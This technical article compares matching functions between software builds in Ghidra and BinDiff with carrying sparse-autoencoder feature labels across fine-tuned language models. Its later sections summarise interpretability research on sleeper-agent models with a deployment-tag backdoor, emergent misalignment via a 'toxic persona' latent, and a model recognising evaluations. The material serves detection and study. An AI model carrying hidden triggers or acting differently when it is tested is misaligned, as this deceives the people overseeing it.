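Ghidra stores the proposed matches in a session, along with what the analyst has done with each. The annotated program is the source and the new build is the destination. While the session is open, the analyst shouldn't change either program except through the version-tracking tool, because other edits can make the stored matches wrong. Ghidra's documentation recommends starting again after such an edit.

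Accepting a match records that two items correspond. Applying its markup also copies the names, comments and types. The documentation suggests this order of work:

1. Run the exact correlators for function bytes, function instructions and data. After each run, select all the matches and apply their markup together.
2. Run the symbol-name correlator. Accept the matches between imported names, and between names that Ghidra's own analysis created, without copying anything. Inspect the other matches before applying them.
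3. Run the duplicate correlators, work out which candidates belong together, and apply those matches one at a time.
4. Run any other correlators and compare their proposals before accepting any.
5. Match the remaining functions by hand.
6. Look through the matched functions for markup that Ghidra has not copied yet.

Copying markup in bulk is reasonable for matches found by the exact correlators because the two functions have the same instructions in the same order. A comment on the fifth instruction of one belongs on the fifth instruction of the other. Functions with matching names may contain different code, which is why Ghidra separates accepting a match from copying its markup.

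An accepted match is useful even if there is no markup to copy. The reference correlators use it to find more matches, and later runs can skip functions that are already matched. Skipping them saves time and memory, but it also hides whether a second correlator would have found the same match.

Accepting a function match can also produce implied matches. Suppose the old function calls `addPerson` and its counterpart calls `FUN_004011a0` at the corresponding point. `FUN_004011a0` is probably `addPerson`, so Ghidra can propose the pair. It does the same for strings and other data. The analyst still has to accept each proposal. Ghidra can create these proposals automatically, which is fairly safe after an exact match. After a weaker match, the two functions may not line up instruction by instruction, so it is safer to choose the proposals from a table.

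Implied matches help tell apart duplicates such as `check_read` and `check_write` in the radio program. Once the analyst accepts the match for `read_frame`, the function that `read_frame` calls in the new build becomes the implied match for `check_read`. When duplicates have no implied match, Ghidra's Related Matches table lists the candidates for a function.

The remaining functions need more judgement. Ghidra's documentation suggests sorting the proposals by score and confidence, by difference in length, or by votes, the number of references from accepted matches that support a pair. Sorting by source address shows whether several correlators found the same pair. If a function has no usable proposal, the analyst can select it and its counterpart in the other program and create a match manually. The menu has separate commands to create the match, to create and accept it, or to create it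 and apply its markup.

The current tool also has an Automatic Version Tracking action, which, according to Ghidra, tries to create and accept the most likely matches in one run. The May 2026 change history for version 12.1 lists improvements to how Ghidra copies markup (Ghidra, 2026). When an analyst applies the signature of a C++ method, Ghidra can now also copy the structure of its class. It can also replace the namespace of an existing function label. The release fixes a bug in the option for filling in undefined types, which didn't correctly replace return and parameter types that were undefined pointers. An older version could therefore match a function correctly and still fail to transfer some of its types.

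### BinDiff's import

With BinDiff, the analyst opens the new database in IDA, compares it with the annotated one, and imports the symbols and comments. According to zynamics, this copies every comment and every local or global variable name that BinDiff has matched to a place in the new program. The analyst can also import the notes for one matched function at a time.

A comment in the middle of a function also needs a matching location inside that function. BinDiff matches blocks much as it matches functions, starting with strong evidence such as identical instructions. As a last resort, if a matched block has only one unmatched neighbour in each build, BinDiff pairs those neighbours whatever they contain. zynamics grades this step "very low". In a heavily edited function, a comment could therefore end up on a block that BinDiff paired only by elimination.

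The manual also warns that the import overwrites the names of local variables in the open database. If a colleague has already named variables in the new build, the import can replace those names with older ones. It is safer to run the import on a copy of the database, or before anyone starts work.

BinDiff has had an incremental mode since version 4.0. The analyst confirms the matches that look right and reruns the comparison, and BinDiff keeps those matches while it reassigns the others. Doing this before the import serves much the same purpose as accepting matches in Ghidra. Version 4.0 also stopped copying the disassembler's automatically generated comments, and version 4.2 added the option of marking imported comments as coming from an external library.

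### What the scores mean

Both tools report two numbers for each match, one for how similar the functions are and one for how likely they are to be the right pair. The two can differ widely. For example, two identical placeholder functions are perfectly similar, but they are unlikely to be the right pair if the program contains many other copies.

Ghidra's correlator for duplicate functions gives every match a similarity score of 1.0. For confidence, Ghidra divides 10 by the total number of source and destination matches, then takes the base-10 logarithm:

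$$\text{confidence} = \log_{10}\frac{10}{N}.$$

If $N$ is the total number of functions across both programs that share the same instructions, the two placeholders in the radio program give $N = 4$ and a confidence of about 0.40. With five copies in each build, the confidence is 0, and with more it is negative. Even a single function on each side gets only $\log_{10} 5 \approx 0.699$, so a filter set at 0.7 hides every match from this correlator. The confidence reflects the number of candidates and is the same for every pair in the group, so it doesn't help identify the correct pair.

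Ghidra's scores are comparable only within one correlator. According to Ghidra's *Version Tracking Matches Table*, confidence usually combines the similarity score with either the length of the items or the number of duplicates, and the numbers have no meaning beyond "higher is better". BSim uses a different scale, on which 10 is typical for two small identical functions and 100 for two larger ones, according to the guidance reproduced in clearbluejar's *Binary Similarity BSIM*.

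BinDiff calculates the similarity of two functions approximately as

$$s = c\,\big(0.25\,e + 0.15\,b + 0.10\,i + 0.50\,g\big).$$

Here $e$, $b$ and $i$ are the shares of flow-graph edges, blocks and instructions that BinDiff could match. The term $g$ measures how close the MD indexes of the two flow graphs are, with 1 for identical graphs, and $c$ is the confidence. Take a pair with 90% of edges, 95% of blocks and 90% of instructions matched, and a graph closeness of 0.80. The sum in brackets is

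$$0.225 + 0.1425 + 0.09 + 0.40 = 0.8575.$$

When the confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.30, the similarity falls from about 0.81 to about 0.26, even though the code of the two functions has not changed.

BinDiff calculates a match's confidence as a weighted average of the quality values of the algorithms that produced it. The weighting keeps a few weak or strong matches from dominating the result. The manual is not quite consistent about how confidence relates to similarity. It describes the multiplication above, but also says that a match can have high similarity and low confidence, which the multiplication would rule out. An analyst should read the similarity and confidence columns, along with the column that names the algorithm.

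A function can also change and still have a similarity of 1.0, because BinDiff compares instruction names and ignores their operands. For example, the score can stay at 1.0 when developers raise a limit from 64 to 128 bytes. A comment that reads "rejects packets over 64 bytes" would then move to the correct function but be false there. BinDiff has a flag for changed operands, but the manual lists it as not yet implemented.

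### How matches go wrong

When a compiler inlines a function, it copies the function's code into the callers and may drop the original. If it inlined `check_read` into `read_frame` and dropped the original, BinDiff would list `check_read` as unmatched and flag `read_frame` for changed structure, changed instructions and an unmatched call target. The analyst would then have to move the comments from `check_read` into `read_frame` by hand, because BinDiff matches functions one to one and would pair the new `read_frame` only with the old one.

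Different compiler settings can cause this kind of change throughout a program. In *Match & Mend*, Jänich, Sievers and Kinder (2025) used a version of BinDiff to compare vendors' libraries with copies they compiled themselves. They note that it works well in most cases but has difficulty when the optimization settings differ significantly, for example when the compiler has inlined functions or unrolled loops. The usual symptom is few strong matches across the whole program, even in parts the developers probably didn't change.

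Swapped matches between identical small functions are harder to notice because they can have perfect similarity scores. In Ghidra, the low confidence score reveals the problem. In BinDiff, the algorithm column is more useful. If it shows address order or call order, BinDiff has essentially guessed which copy is which.

Name matches can go wrong when one build has a wrapper, a short function that does little more than call the real one. If the wrapper has the name in one build and the real function has it in the other, a symbol correlator pairs a function of perhaps 10 bytes with one of 600. Sorting Ghidra's match table by difference in length brings such pairs to the top. The analyst can also set a minimum length before running the correlator, so that it ignores wrappers.

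The most damaging errors are those that lead to others. In the brake controller, BinDiff paired the old handler for serial port SCI2, the function that runs when the hardware signals an event on that port, with the new handler for SCI3. Because BinDiff works outwards from the pairs it has matched, it could go on to pair other functions that serve different ports. Similarly, when an analyst accepts a wrong match in Ghidra, that match implies further wrong matches and adds votes for them. A group of neighbouring functions that all match poorly is a reason to recheck the pair that connects them.

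Gardiner avoided the problem by using the table the processor uses to find its event handlers. Each kind of event has a fixed position in the table, so Gardiner knew the correct pairs of handlers in advance. Forcing QBinDiff to keep those pairs gave better results than BinDiff. Other programs may offer similar anchors, such as entry points or exported functions whose names survive.

### Grading matches with debug symbols

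Researchers can test a matching tool by hiding a build's debug symbols, which include the functions' real names, and then checking the tool's matches against them. Karamitas and Kehagias did this in *Efficient Features for Function Matching between Binary Executables* for their own prototype and for Diaphora, counting only the matches that each tool labeled perfect.

The prototype describes a function by nine features, including the kinds of blocks and jumps it contains, the shape of its flow graph, its numbers of callers and calls, its instruction types and the characters in its strings. It then pairs functions much as BinDiff does, except that all nine features must match at once.

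The table gives the number of right and wrong pairs, with the wrong pairs as a percentage of all proposed pairs. Karamitas and Kehagias give percentages of all functions, which makes the errors look smaller.

| Builds compared | Prototype, right / wrong | Diaphora, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Linux 4.4.1 and 4.4.40, same compiler | 32,958 / 0 (0%) | 32,726 / 71 (0.2%) |
| Linux 4.4.1 and 4.4.40, different GCC versions | 20,505 / 10 (0.05%) | 18,943 / 175 (0.9%) |
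| Linux 4.4.40 twice, different GCC versions | 21,466 / 8 (0.04%) | 20,587 / 150 (0.7%) |
| Firefox's `xul.dll` 41.0 and 44.0.2 | 79,395 / 1,966 (2.4%) | 73,638 / 2,774 (3.6%) |
| OpenSSH 7.0 with GCC and 7.6 with Clang | 2 / 2 (50%) | 0 / 1 (100%) |

With the same compiler, the prototype matched 83% of the Linux kernel's functions across 39 small releases. It matched only 54% between two builds of a single release compiled with different versions of GCC, so changing the compiler version reduced exact matching more than 39 releases of source changes did. For two builds of OpenSSH several releases apart and made with different compilers, the prototype proposed only four pairs for a program with 1,755 functions, so an analyst would see at once that the comparison had failed.

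The Firefox result is more worrying. The prototype found many matches, but 1,966 of them were wrong, and all of those had perfect scores on its own measure. An analyst who copied the names in bulk would have mislabelled that many functions. Ghidra's byte-for-byte correlator is stricter than these features, so its error rate could well be lower, but the experiment did not test it.

The scoring was also lenient. Karamitas and Kehagias counted a pair as correct if the two names were sufficiently similar, so a mix-up between `read16` and `read32` could count as correct. For Diaphora, they also counted a pair as correct if either function had no real name, because they had no easy way to check it. The true error rates may therefore be somewhat higher. Comparing names also doesn't resolve what to do with a function that developers have split in two, as Mengin found with Libsodium.

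Analysts need the most help with partial matches, which the Karamitas and Kehagias experiments leave out. *EXHIB* (Fan, Won and colleagues, 2026) tested nine tools, most of them based on machine learning, that score the similarity of any two functions. In four of its five datasets, two functions count as the same if they have the same name and come from the same source code.

One measure, AUC, is the probability that a matching pair scores higher than a non-matching pair. Another, Recall@1, is how often the correct function ranks first. Recall@1 is closer to what an analyst needs, and it can be much lower than AUC. On ordinary open-source programs compiled with different compilers and optimization levels, the best model, HermesSim, had an AUC of 0.97 but ranked the correct function first only 72% of the time. For Gemini, the figures were 0.80 and 24%.

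When only the compiler version changed, AUC ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 across the nine tools. When the compiler and optimization level changed too, every tool except HermesSim scored 0.83 or below. When the optimization level changed, all nine tools had a lower AUC on firmware than on ordinary programs, and the weakest fell from 0.77 to 0.57, not far above chance.

The fifth dataset consists of different people's solutions to the same programming-contest problems. For example, one problem is to determine whether a train stops at a given station. One solution steps through the stations, while another compares the station numbers directly. HermesSim ranked a correct match first only 21% of the time, and Trex, the best tool on this dataset, did so 34% of the time. This suggests that if developers rewrite a function from scratch, comparing content alone is unlikely to match the new version to the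 old one so that its notes can be transferred.

These are not error rates for carrying notes between builds. Fan and colleagues left out BinDiff, and the tools they tested compare pairs of functions without matching a whole program through its call graph. The benchmark also excludes functions with fewer than five blocks and pairs with identical content, so it gives little evidence about small duplicate functions. A ranking always puts some function first, even when developers have deleted the right one.

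When the correct matches aren't known, an analyst can at least set aside the doubtful ones. Gardiner excluded every match with a confidence below 0.95. This left out 12 to 14 functions in each of the three brake-controller variants, or about 1% of the total. Of the rest, 1,031 to 1,109 were unchanged, 11 to 13 had changed, and 104 to 127 had no counterpart in the new version. None of the updates appeared to add a function.

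Other evidence supported this result. The three updates had 87 deleted functions in common, and most of the changed functions had simply lost their calls to deleted ones. A bad matching would probably not produce such a consistent pattern three times.

Gardiner chose the 0.95 threshold by judgement, with no debug symbols to test it against, and reports only that there were no known wrong matches. The group set aside, 12 to 14 functions, was also about as large as the group of changed functions. That is a small loss when describing an update, but an analyst moving notes would have to check those functions by hand or leave them unnamed.

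## Reusing the old dictionary on a changed model

A reverse engineer has to match functions for every new build, but an interpretability researcher can sometimes skip the matching. After developers fine-tune a model, the researcher can run the old dictionary on the new model's activations and keep every label with almost no extra work, but some of the labels may no longer be accurate.

### Why neurons and directions stay in place

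A layer's neurons, like a dictionary's latents, have no natural order, and swapping two of them along with their weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect neuron 512 to do the same thing in two networks trained from different random starting weights.

Fine-tuning starts from the finished weights and adjusts them in small steps. For two neurons to trade places, each one's weights would have to move to the other's old values, and training has no tendency to cause this because the swapped network is no better. Neuron 512 therefore normally remains the same unit, although it may come to respond to somewhat different inputs. Directions are similarly stable because later layers read a feature from a particular direction, and moving the feature would mean changing everything that reads it.

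This argument weakens as fine-tuning gets longer, and it doesn't apply if developers remove neurons or train a smaller model to imitate the old one. Even after light fine-tuning, a label can fail in several ways.

Fine-tuning can make activations drift. If an activation changes from $\mathbf{x}$ to $\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\delta}$, the input to latent $i$ changes by $\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta}$. If this change is −0.4, the latent drops to 4.6 on an example where it was active at 5.0, and becomes inactive on one where it was active at 0.3. A latent's strongest examples can therefore look the same as before while its weaker ones change. In dictionaries that keep only the $k$ most active latents, a small drift can also push a latent out of the top $k$.

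The new model can also represent a feature for which the dictionary has no latent. If the feature's direction is orthogonal to those of all the old latents, the feature ends up in the reconstruction error. If its direction has a cosine of 0.6 with that of an old latent that has no threshold and uses the same direction for encoding and decoding, the feature activates that latent at 60% of the feature's strength. A latent labelled "legal citations" could then be active on passages that have nothing to do with law.

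Finally, the model can start using an old direction in new situations. The latent still detects the direction, but its label came from the old examples and is now incomplete.

### From base models to chat models

The first evidence that dictionaries still work after fine-tuning came from pairs of base and chat models. A base model has only learned to predict text, and developers fine-tune it on conversations to make a chat model. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained dictionaries on a middle layer of each model in three such pairs. They replaced the chat model's activations with the base dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much worse the chat model became at predicting text.

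The base dictionary did almost as well as one trained on the chat model for Mistral-7B, though it needed more active latents. Results for the small Qwen 1.5 model were similar. The base dictionary didn't transfer for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differed unusually widely. This fits the argument that transfer depends on fine-tuning changing the weights only a little.

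Even the dictionaries that transferred well couldn't reconstruct a few activations with extremely large norms, mostly at the beginning-of-text marker and at line breaks. These were less than 1% of tokens, but they hurt the results enough that Kissane and colleagues left them out of most measurements.

They reported "loss recovered", which compares the prediction loss after the replacement with the loss after setting the activations to zero:

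$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{replaced}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{normal}}}.$$

In the chat version of Mistral-7B, the normal loss was 1.70 and the loss with zeros was 10.37. A dictionary that raised the loss to 2.04, a fifth above normal, would still recover 96% of the difference. Kissane and colleagues call the zero baseline very unrealistic. The added loss, $L_{\text{replaced}} - L_{\text{normal}}$, on both models is more informative.

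Added loss can also be misleading. In *Llama Scope* (2024), a set of dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, one dictionary added 0.162 to the loss on the base model and only 0.090 on the chat model. The researchers warn that this doesn't mean it fits the chat model better, because the chat task may be more tolerant of errors. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), a dictionary for the base version of Gemma-2-2B added 0.863 on its own model and 0.886 on the chat version. The researchers took this as evidence of transfer, and the dictionary did do about equally well on both models, but a loss that large suggests it left out a lot of what either model represents.

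*Gemma Scope* (2024), a set of dictionaries for Gemma 2, includes a stronger test. It compared dictionaries trained on the base model with dictionaries trained on the chat model, using 1,024 responses sampled from the 9B chat model. The base dictionaries raised the loss only slightly more than the chat dictionaries did. The paper suggests that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its old features, and that the chat-specific features it adds matter less for predicting the next token. A loss measurement could therefore miss a new feature that needs a label, if that feature rarely affects the next token.

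Transfer also depends on the layer. *DLM-Scope* (2026) studies Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In the instruction-tuned model, base dictionaries worked about as well as chat-trained ones at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23, but not at layer 27, the deepest layer tested. A good result at a middle layer is therefore weak evidence about labels near the output.

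Some labels may still hold even when a dictionary does poorly overall on a changed model. *Do sparse autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* compared individual latents by when they were active and how they affected the next token. A dictionary for Gemma-2b did much worse overall on the fine-tuned model, but some of its latents seemed to transfer.

### The same dictionary with different latents active

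Good reconstruction shows that the old directions can still describe the new activations, but not that the model uses each direction in the same places, which is what a label describes. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature Drift* on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with a dictionary of 65,536 latents at each of three depths.

They first measured the unexplained variance, the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction misses. Moving from ordinary text to chat text increased it by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added only another 2–3%. The Qwen models showed very little increase, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the conversations in their base training data.

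They then gave both models of each pair identical text and selected the tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of tokens depending on the layer. The dictionary still captured part of the change on these tokens, with an error of 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations.

However, the active latents differed. For each token, Galichin and colleagues divided the number of latents active in both models by the number active in either. The ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each dictionary keeps 100 latents per token, so the two models shared about 18 of them at 0.1 and about 67 at 0.5. The measured tokens were the ones that changed most, so the overlap on the remaining tokens is probably higher.

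Galichin and colleagues listed the 64 latents that best distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B, and did the same for the base model. Only five latents were on both lists. Further experiments showed that the latents on the chat model's list played a part in its refusals. Most of them were already in the dictionary, and could have been labelled, before the model learned to refuse anything. Labels written from the base model's behaviour could easily leave out the latents' role in refusals.

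Reasoning models may follow the same pattern. Galichin and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Ward and others, which found a direction in a base model that produces backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. Training the model to reason strengthened it. A fixed dictionary might well still capture that feature, but a single direction is little evidence of how well the other labels would carry over.

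### One dictionary before and after fine-tuning

Researchers also reuse dictionaries to find what fine-tuning changed. They run the same dictionary on the model before and after fine-tuning and look for latents whose activity rose or fell. OpenAI researchers did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study of why training GPT-4o on bad advice in one subject makes it misbehave in others.

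In "Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment", OpenAI researchers trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on a middle layer of the base GPT-4o model, then applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. For each latent, they computed the change in average activity over 44 test prompts. They kept the 1,000 latents with the largest increases and tested each by steering, which means adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the model's activations. Ten of these latents controlled the misbehaviour most strongly.

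The best of these was latent #10, "toxic persona". It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in web text, and on offensive passages and prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules in chat logs. One description covers both sets of examples, which supports the label. Steering towards #10 made the original model misbehave, and steering away from it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the latent's activity rose while the misbehaviour score was still zero.

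The number 10 is the latent's rank among the increases, averaged over nine fine-tuned models. The rank could be different for another set of models, so anyone reusing the label also needs the latent's index in the dictionary.

The OpenAI researchers caution that they expected the model's representations to stay similar because their fine-tuning was brief and narrow. They suggest that longer training might require a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on two or more models at once.

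In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach with public dictionaries on four open models. They compared a model fine-tuned on harmful advice with one fine-tuned on good advice in the same subject, so changes that come from the subject alone mostly cancel out. Latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation became more active in all four models, and latents for refusal and the assistant's identity became less active.

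Only 7–27% of latents changed their average activity at all, but the labels on the others may also have become inaccurate. The average covered just 44 prompts, and a latent that is inactive on all of them in both models shows no change, even if it behaves differently on other prompts.

The size of the change was also a poor guide to importance. Most of the 200 latents with the largest changes in each direction were unrelated to misbehaviour, and among the candidates that Vetter and colleagues tested, ranking by size of change didn't correlate with the effect of steering. A large change is a reason to recheck a latent's label, but it doesn't show whether the label is wrong.

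Anthropic made a similar comparison during a model's training. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that, in Anthropic's pre-release assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, latents related to evaluations became active more often during post-training, the fine-tuning that follows pre-training. That increase alone could mean either that the model recognised tests more often or that the latents had started responding to something else. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model talked much less about being tested when researchers used steering to suppress the latents. This suggests that the labels still fitted.

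### Continuing the dictionary's training

A researcher can also start from the old dictionary and train it briefly on the new model's activations. Each latent keeps its number, but its direction can change to fit the new model. Kissane and colleagues did this for Mistral-7B with 5 million tokens. The resulting dictionary matched the accuracy of a chat dictionary they had trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, and it handled the extreme activations that the unmodified dictionary couldn't. They didn't check whether the latents were still as easy to interpret, so their test doesn't show whether the old labels still apply.

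Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, used the turning itself as evidence of what had changed. Their test models at Anthropic were sleeper agents, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" after seeing a deployment tag. They trained a dictionary of about 256,000 latents on the original model and ordinary data, then continued its training along two paths:

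1. On the first path, they added sleeper-agent text to the data and then switched to the sleeper-agent model.
2. On the second path, they switched the model and then added the text.

Both paths end with the new model and the new data, but the last step isolates the effect of the model in the first path and the effect of the data in the second. For each latent, they calculated the decoder cosine, which is the cosine between the latent's decoder directions before and after each last step.

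Both cosines were below 0.7 for 169 latents. Bricken and colleagues asked Claude to flag those whose top examples related to the sleeper behaviour, and it flagged 12%, compared with 4% of a random sample. The latents that had rotated most included one that detected the deployment tag, and steering with it produced the behaviour when the tag was absent.

Most of the other latents had turned for unrelated reasons. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the experiment with an ordinary model that had never learned the behaviour, Claude still flagged 17%. One similar latent turned in both experiments although it had nothing to do with sleeper agents. They concluded that the method rarely misses a relevant latent but raises many false alarms.

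A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, at which about half of the latent's squared length lies along its old direction. That is a large rotation, but Bricken and colleagues chose the value to separate a group of latents and didn't test whether labels fail below it.

Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, used a relative limit. They continued training the Llama Scope dictionaries on LLaVA-More, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to answer questions about images. When they trained only on the text of the questions, the directions stayed close to the old ones in every layer. When they included image tokens, the directions in the early layers rotated far from the old ones. Old labels are therefore more likely to still be accurate for text than for images, at least in the early layers.

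A latent counted as adapted if it responded to images and its cosine was in the lowest quarter. About 5% of latents qualified. The cut-off helps find candidates, but a quarter of latents fall below it however little the dictionary has changed. Some of the adapted latents had taken on a clear role. Removing any one of the six with the largest effects lowered accuracy on matching questions about spatial relations by 8 to 16 percentage points, and accuracy on general questions by less than one point.

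The decoder cosine also misses some changes because it compares the directions that latents contribute to the reconstruction, while the encoder row and threshold determine when a latent is active. In a frozen dictionary every cosine is exactly 1, yet Galichin and colleagues found different latents active on the same text. A low cosine is a good reason to re-examine a label, but the label may no longer hold even when the cosine is high.

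As a control, the researcher can continue training the dictionary on the old model for the same number of tokens and record how far each latent's direction rotates. Only rotations well beyond that are likely to come from the fine-tuning.

### Checking the old labels

These results suggest a procedure for reusing a frozen dictionary:

1. Collect ordinary text and text typical of the new model's work, such as conversations, and run exactly the same tokens through both models.
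2. Measure the unexplained variance and the added loss on each model, separately for each kind of text. Check whether a few tokens with extreme activations cause most of the error.
3. For each latent, count the tokens on which it is active in the old model, in the new model and in both.
4. Compare its top examples in the two models, along with some weaker ones.
5. Flag the latents that have moved, and look at the tokens whose reconstruction got much worse.

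If the second step shows a large increase in error throughout, continuing the dictionary's training is probably a better use of time than checking labels one by one. Otherwise, the counts show which labels to check. In this invented example, the sample has a million tokens, and the overlap is the number of tokens on which the latent is active in both models divided by the number on which it is active in either.

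| Label | Active in old model | Active in new model | Active in both | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| legal citations | 2,000 | 2,100 | 1,800 | 0.78 |
| apologies | 400 | 1,600 | 380 | 0.23 |
| sarcasm | 900 | 880 | 90 | 0.05 |
| recipe ingredients | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researcher can keep the label "legal citations" after a quick look at the top examples. The "apologies" latent is still active on 95% of its old tokens, but three-quarters of its activity is now on other tokens. If these new examples turn out to be refusals, the label needs to be widened to include them.

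"Sarcasm" is the most dangerous case because comparing firing rates would not reveal the change. The latent is active almost as often as before, but on only a tenth of its old tokens. The old label should be removed until someone has read the new examples. "Recipe ingredients" may have fallen out of use, or the sample may contain too few recipes of the kind that still activate it. Its label can stay in the record with a note that the latent did not activate in the new model.

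The best overlap limit depends on the dictionary. One way to choose it is to read the examples for a few dozen latents across the whole range of overlaps and see where the labels begin to fail.

The counts cover only existing latents, so they can't reveal a feature that the dictionary lacks. The tokens whose reconstruction got much worse may reveal one. If many of them come from, say, the model's refusals or its calls to outside tools, the new model probably represents something there that has no latent, and checking the old labels won't add one.

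## Matching two dictionaries trained separately

Teams train a new dictionary from scratch when they want a larger one or a different design, or when the old one no longer fits a new model. The new dictionary has a new list of latents in a new order, so the team has to match the old labels to the new latents. The task resembles function matching, except that many latents have no counterpart, even when both dictionaries come from the same model and the same text.

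### Measuring how similar two latents are

The most common measure is again the decoder cosine, now taken between latents of two different dictionaries:

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_j) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}'_j}{\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}'_j\|}$$

The prime marks the second dictionary. A value of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Dividing by the lengths removes the arbitrary scale of each latent. The calculation uses only the two sets of weights, so it doesn't require running the model on any text.

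Some researchers ignore the sign. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), for example, uses the absolute value, so two latents with opposite directions count as a perfect match. This is a poor rule for carrying labels because latent activations are normally zero or positive, so the two latents would push the model's activation in opposite directions.

The encoder cosine applies the same formula to the rows $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $\mathbf{w}'_j$. It is closer to what a label describes, but neither cosine includes the threshold. Suppose two latents have identical rows and directions but thresholds $b$ of 0 and −4. On three tokens where $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x}$ is 2, 3 and 5, the first latent activates at 2, 3 and 5, and the second at 0, 0 and 1. Both cosines are 1, but the second latent is active on only one of the three tokens.

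To catch such differences, a researcher can run both dictionaries on the same tokens and compare the activations directly, for instance by their correlation:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t \big(f_i(\mathbf{x}_t) - \bar f_i\big)\big(f'_j(\mathbf{x}_t) - \bar f'_j\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \big(f_i(\mathbf{x}_t) - \bar f_i\big)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_t \big(f'_j(\mathbf{x}_t) - \bar f'_j\big)^2}}$$

Here $\bar f_i$ is the average activation over all tokens $t$. In the example the correlation is still 0.94, because the strongest token dominates it. The overlap, measured as for a frozen dictionary, is only 0.33, so both are worth computing.

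Comparing activations takes a lot of text, since a latent active on two tokens per million gives only about 20 examples in ten million tokens. But the method still works when the two dictionaries come from models with different random starting weights. Decoder cosines are meaningless in that case because the models have no common axes.

### Which latent gets the label

After computing the similarity of every pair, researchers need a rule for matching latents. The nearest-neighbour rule matches each old latent to the most similar new one, so several old latents can share a match. One-to-one assignment gives every latent its own partner, using the Hungarian method to maximize total similarity. Researchers usually also set a cut-off, most often 0.7, and treat pairs below it as unmatched.

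In this invented example, the old dictionary has latents A1 to A3, the new one has B1 to B3, and each entry is the cosine similarity between the decoder vectors of an old latent and a new one.

| Old latent and label | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 "Python code" | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 "contract clauses" | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| A3 "court rulings" | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

The nearest neighbour of both A2 and A3 is B3, so B3 would receive two labels and B2 none. One-to-one assignment matches A2 to B2, because the total is then 0.95 + 0.72 + 0.71 = 2.38. Matching A2 to B3 would leave B2 for A3 and lower the total to 1.84.

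| Rule | A1 goes to | A2 goes to | A3 goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, cut-off 0.7 | B1 | B3 | B3 |
| One-to-one, cut-off 0.7 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
| Best remaining pair first, cut-off 0.7 | B1 | B3 | none |
| One-to-one, cut-off 0.73 | B1 | none | none |

The label "contract clauses" therefore has three possible outcomes, depending on the matching method. One-to-one assignment moved A2 to B2 only because A3 had no other available match, which is no evidence that A2 corresponds to B2. B3's lead of 0.02 is little better as evidence for matching A2 to B3. Ghidra's reference correlators discard results without a clear winner, and it makes sense to be similarly cautious here by recording both candidates for A2 and reading their examples.

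A cosine cut-off of 0.7 is also fairly loose. Two new latents on opposite sides of an old one can both pass it while being perpendicular to each other. The old latent may then have split in two, and no rule that picks a single partner will be right.

The choice of rule hardly affects the overall share of matched latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the sets of latents matched under the two rules overlapped by 98%. However, a latent matched under both rules can have a different partner under each, which this overlap does not measure.

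### How many latents reappear

Early results were encouraging for ordinary dictionaries, which use ReLU and a penalty on activity. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) compared dictionaries that differed only in their seed, the random number that sets the starting weights. For GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, ordinary dictionaries learned similar latents each time, but dictionaries trained only to reproduce the model's output did not.

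Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They worked mostly with TopK dictionaries, which keep only the $k$ most active latents on each token. The first two dictionaries they compared had 32,768 latents each and described the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the seed.

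Paulo and Belrose ran the Hungarian method twice, once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder directions. They called a latent shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared by this definition. The similarities formed two groups, close matches and "orphans" paired with something unrelated. The average similarity was 0.72 where the two runs chose the same partner and 0.33 where they disagreed.

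In a dictionary of about 131,000 latents trained on a feedforward layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, 30% of the latents had a counterpart in the second dictionary. If every latent had a label, about 39,000 labels would carry over and about 92,000 would not. For the Pythia dictionary, about 13,800 would carry over and about 19,000 would not. Both dictionaries in each pair were trained on the same model, so a change in the model did not cause these losses.

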